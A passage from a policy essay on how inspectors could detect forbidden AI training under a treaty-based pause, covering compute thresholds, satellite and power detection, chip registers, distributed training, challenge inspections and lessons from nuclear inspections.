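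A trained model is also much easier to bring home. The army needed Soviet trains and ships to empty Lipetsk, but a model is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives, and its owner can send it home the day it is finished. Closing or even bombing the foreign site afterwards would not remove the copy at home.

The draft does little to address this. When the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, restrict the offender's AI work, take away its hardware or call for sanctions, but its listed powers don't include deleting the model. Declared data centres may keep running existing models, since the agreement mainly aims to stop new training. Inspectors at home would therefore need to check which model the chips were running, as well as whether they were training one.

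## Finding an undeclared training site

An undeclared site is a facility that is subject to a limit but that nobody has reported to the inspectors. How hard it is to find depends mostly on its size, which depends on the limit.

### How big the site has to be

An H100's rated speed is 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If a run gets 35 per cent of that speed for 90 days, each chip contributes about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 186,000 chips. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the site would draw about 260 megawatts (MW), about as much as 240,000 American homes.

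The limit in MIRI's draft treaty is 10^24 FLOP. By the same calculation, a training run at that limit would need about 370 chips and half a megawatt, which is less power than 500 homes use.

Two existing laws set thresholds in between. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26. Neither law forbids larger runs, but either threshold could serve as the limit in a pause.

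| Limit in FLOP | Where it comes from | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft treaty | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 3,700 | 5 MW |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 37,000 | 52 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | This example | 186,000 | 260 MW |

The assumed power per chip fits published estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts a data centre with 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip. The report's 2025 edition gives 130 MW for 100,000 chips, or 1.3 kW each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 MW for the same number, or about 1.5 kW each.

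The number of chips is less certain. H100s run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which would halve the number needed. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, and if that had held since the H100 came out in 2022, the 260 MW site would need only about 40 MW with 2026 chips. The draft treaty's commentary gives 12 days for 1,000 H100s to complete a 10^24 run, but that assumes full rated speed. At 35 per cent of that speed, the run would take about 33 days.

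### Satellites and power

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of the size at which each detection method stops working, reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. Analysts recognise these buildings mainly by their cooling equipment. With the assumptions above, a 10 MW site could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore forces a violator to build something that satellites can see. With a limit of 10^26, a violator could stay below 10 MW by spreading the run over two years, which would need only about 6 MW. With a limit of 10^24, a 90-day run would need a site about one-twentieth of the size that satellites can reliably find.

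Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, has searched for large data centres using only public sources, such as permits, company documents and satellite images. It found facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. A government that also searched for smaller sites would find more.

Power consumption is a useful clue for the same large sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start analysing the electricity grid or looking for private generators within a year. But they cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW, most of which do ordinary work. A state could also avoid the grid by using a naval reactor. Some produce enough electricity for a very large site, although setting one up in secret would be difficult.

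A violator might also try to hide a data centre under the sea. Teague and colleagues found that someone training a model on 100,000 H100s there could manage power and cooling but not repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run was interrupted about every three hours, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule on the seabed. The heat would be hard to detect from above in most waters. But building the capsules takes skills similar to those needed for submarine hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Only some 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that inspectors would have their best chance of finding such a site during construction, and that a violator would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

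None of the German leaks resembled detection by satellite. Satellite images would easily have revealed Lipetsk, with its five large hangars and dozens of fighters, but the airfield would have looked like a Soviet air base, as the Germans intended. Similarly, a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show who is using it.

### Why Scher and Thiergart would track the chips

Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to track AI chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, and several such clusters could work together on one training run.

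They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI. Some data centres run classified government networks, which no state would gladly open to foreigners. An inspector who got in would still have to find out whether there were AI chips inside and what they were being used for.

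They also argue that few companies can make the chips. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, that only three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory.

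Scher and Thiergart still want inspectors to watch data centres. They think a search for buildings might work well if the agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips. The example above has 186,000 chips at the highest limit and 370 at the lowest, so their advice matters most for a strict agreement like MIRI's.

Tracking new chips doesn't locate existing ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Even the low end of that range could be enough for the 5 × 10^26 run.

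If inspectors could account for every new chip, they would need to find existing hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That first count would probably be the hardest part of the system. Scher and Thiergart believe that governments could set up a register of chips and start counting them in declared data centres within a year, given enough political will.

### Location checks

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Several servers together can usually locate the chip well enough to identify the country. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, because anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expected such a system to take two to four years.

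Smuggling has made this a political issue in the United States. The Chip Security Act would make chip companies verify where their advanced processors are. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee approved it in March 2026, the same month that prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

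The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the requirements for these checks new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia staff privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that of course they could do the checks. Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

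Nvidia has since moved partway towards what he described. According to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the company announced at the end of November that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology. The bill had not yet become law.

Location checks do not stop a diverted chip from working. Foster plans to propose next year that each advanced chip be required to confirm its licence before it connects. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. A foreign company can rent it over the internet while the chip stays at its declared location. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

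The German army would have had trouble with a system like this. Its Fokker fighters were officially bound for Argentina, but a check in 1925 would have found them in Russia. The closest comparable leak is Mertens's 1930 list of aircraft that had left for Russia, which gave departure dates but probably the wrong destination for most of them.

### Money

Large training runs require large hardware purchases. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study by a MIRI researcher, uses a price of $25,000 per H100. At that price, the chips for the 5 × 10^26 run would cost about $4.6 billion, and those for a 10^24 run about $9 million, which many companies could spend without attracting attention. Rahman thinks private firms in market economies could hardly hide purchases in the hundreds of millions of dollars, since auditors already look for companies that split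 up payments to avoid reporting rules.

The record on smuggling is less encouraging. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report from May 2026, reports, citing a senator's office, at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than 100 million dollars each. At Rahman's price, 100 million dollars would buy about 4,000 H100s, enough for a 10^25 run in 90 days. Investigators identified these networks only after chips had reached their buyers.

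Banks and tax offices already trace payments, so this method needs little new technology, but only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include it. Tracing payments works much better against companies than against governments, which can pay from a secret budget and tell the auditors what to ignore, as the German defence ministry did.

In the Lohmann affair, a journalist traced the money to the navy's film company but not to its submarines. Financial investigators looking for an AI site would probably also find only part of the operation. They might identify a company that had bought too many chips but need someone else to tell them where the chips were.

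### People who talk

Whistleblowers can report what satellites can't see, such as what a training run is for and who ordered it. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods most likely to work, and such programmes don't need new technology.

The United States may soon have a reward programme for reporting chip smuggling. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report, and employers could not punish the person who made it. The House had not yet voted on the bill then. The bill does not cover training, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for forbidden training runs.

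The German case supports offering informants a reward. The Stettin dockers, the unpaid workers from the Volga gas plant and Hugo Junkers all talked because of money, and the army kept some of them quiet by paying them. But a reward would have been less effective at Lipetsk, where the army had chosen every German for his loyalty.

Rahman rates whistleblowing as highly effective against private violators but weak against states. A government can prosecute people who talk, as Germany did. An American reward doesn't protect someone who lives under the government he is reporting, and his family may also be within its reach.

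Intelligence services already recruit sources in places where nobody would volunteer, intercept messages, and break into computers. They could also watch for AI researchers who drop out of sight, since there are so few of them.

Poland's informant in Berlin is the obvious parallel in the German case. A modern intelligence service could check a report like his against satellite images and would be less likely to put the tank school in the wrong town. But it would still have trouble using the information without exposing its source.

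### Challenge inspections

Inspectors eventually have to visit a suspected site. A challenge inspection can turn a suspicion raised by any of the other methods into evidence that other governments will accept, because inspectors can enter the building and count the chips. The techniques are old, so states could begin inspections as soon as they agreed on the rules.

Inspectors need a tip to find such a site, because MIRI's draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in each state and, at a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the forbidden equipment would fit in an ordinary office building. They also need to arrive quickly, since 370 chips come in fewer than 50 servers, which a few vans could carry away. For a site this small, the draft's power to search departing vehicles before inspectors enter may matter more than the inspection.

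The inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty are a weaker precedent than Rahman suggests. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year, but the visits went to bases the other side had declared, and they stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. They show that rivals can accept inspectors at short notice, but we can learn little from them about searching for sites a rival denies having.

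The Control Commission had wider rights than either treaty gives, but they helped little because German liaison officers knew its destinations in advance.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer can split its chips among several buildings. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then exchange their adjustments over the internet and average them. This needs far less communication than ordinary training, in which thousands of chips exchange data constantly over very fast links.

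MIRI's draft treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so it forbids unregistered distributed training above its 16-H100 threshold. But inspectors who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a network if its owner denied it.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced a change to close this gap. Clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register, even if their chips were slow. Memory limits the size of the model a site can hold, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so the original rule would have let an unregistered site hold a much larger model than intended. Under the new rule, a violator would have to train a smaller model than would be ideal or split the model between sites, which wastes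 computing power. MIRI estimated that a violator would need five times as many sites and pay nearly twice as much.

The forthcoming report summarised in that post was Rahman's study, which came out in May and appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In the full report, a violator would also need about five times as many sites, but the extra cost is roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The post referred more loosely to "frontier-scale" models, which may explain the difference. The report's figure is safer because it applies to a stated run size.

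Rahman's main finding, from simulations, is that a developer using only unregistered sites could exceed the 10^24 limit in his own institute's draft treaty with less than $2 million of hardware. Exceeding the EU's 10^25 limit would take $31 million of hardware, and California's 10^26 limit $3.8 billion. These figures allow up to two years for each run. The memory rule hardly helps at the 10^24 limit, because such a small run needs only a few sites and a modest model.

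At the higher limits, the violator gets much less for the money. In the simulation, the 3.8-billion-dollar run would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP but produce a model only about as good as one that an ordinary data centre could train with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so more than nine-tenths of the computing would be wasted.

Nobody has tested this at the scale that matters. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of even the draft's limit, and Rahman had to extrapolate from experiments that mostly used 16 sites or fewer. He assumes that the violator has plenty of training data, which may be too generous. But Google and others are still improving the method, so the estimates may be too low for later years. The conclusion that small runs can escape notice is fairly secure, but the estimated cost of the largest runs could be far off.

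MIRI's post argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and that somebody would talk. The largest network in the full report has fewer than 5,000 sites. That would still mean keeping far more people quiet than the German army had to trust at Kama, but the argument doesn't apply to a 10^24 run with only a handful of sites.

Rahman thinks watching internet traffic is nearly useless and a register with location checks is the best defence. He rates the register as highly effective against private violators and moderately effective against states. He concludes that no single method would stop a determined state, but that several together could expose one. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about the search, arguing that as the forbidden amount of computing shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other parts of the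 system fail. The two views are compatible if inspectors account for nearly all chips at the start, but hard to reconcile if a few hundred thousand remain missing.

### Forbidden work in declared data centres

A violator may not need a secret site, because a declared data centre already has the chips, the electricity and an innocent reason to exist. German officers similarly hid basic flight training in civilian schools.

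A low limit is easier to break undetected. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 run in 90 days with less than 0.4 per cent of its chips, so inspectors would have to account for the site's work to within a fraction of a per cent to notice. At a limit of 5 × 10^26, the same site could not finish a run of that size in 90 days even if it did nothing else.

The simplest check is to count chip-hours. In the system Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator records every job, inspectors confirm a sample of the records, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. To confirm a job, inspectors could rerun part of it in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. No such data centre exists, and the operator would have to hand over some of its most valuable code. Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of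 chips, so that the chips could still answer users' questions but the groups could not easily train a model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods because it needs no access to code.

Inspectors can also look for implausible claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. It also proposes that inspectors check buildings for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, and ask suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment what they have delivered.

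Most of these checks are not ready. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* names three that researchers should work on first: reliable proof of what the chips have been doing, frequent erasing of their memory, and very accurate recalculation of their output. Its author thinks that without them, training in monitored data centres "would hardly slow at all". David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, reached a similar view on 1 December. He expects that a treaty signed today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert and used AI tools for much of the research, but Scher and Thiergart also wrote that the vast majority of methods needed years of development.

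Switching off is crude but reliable, because inspectors can easily see whether a building is drawing power. But it would also stop all permitted work in the same buildings, so governments would be much less willing to agree to it.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced the same choice between checking declared sites and searching for hidden ones. Until the 1990s its inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states had reported. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been secretly working to enrich uranium for years. Some of the work was done in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly.

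The agency responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it report much more, including their uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask for access to other places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The chip register that Scher and Thiergart propose takes the same approach, because it covers the supply chain as well as the finished facility.

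Even so, outsiders found the best-known secret sites of the following years. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Western intelligence services knew about Fordow, a second Iranian plant inside a mountain, before Iran admitted to it in 2009. Inspectors became important once they could go in and measure what was there. That suggests an AI inspectorate should expect most of its tips to come from governments and defectors, and should have a way to receive them.

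North Korea shows what can happen after a successful detection. In 1992 inspectors' samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had made, and the agency demanded access to two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

Small measurement errors are also a problem at declared nuclear plants. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the agency's estimate. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and seals as well as on the accounts, and they would have to do the same in a data centre.

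The comparison has weak points. Uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later, while a trained model leaves no trace on the building. Scher and Thiergart also note that AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Millions of AI chips are in ordinary commercial use, whereas few companies have a legitimate reason to enrich uranium. But a chip factory is much harder to build in secret than a small enrichment plant, so inspectors may find it easier to control the supply of chips.

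States may also refuse to let AI inspectors see as much. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they allow checking. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow did best, with 59 for START I and 57 for New START. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scored 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to both sides having equal reason and power to demand checks, and find that agreements among many states usually have weaker checks. They expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting than on deep access. MIRI's draft would have many members, but its council would consist of the United States and China, so its inspections might be closer to those in the Washington–Moscow treaties.

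The biggest difference is that the amount needed for a violation shrinks. A bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. After two years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 10^23, which some 40 H100s could supply in 90 days. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though inspectors would find that research even harder to detect than a few dozen chips.
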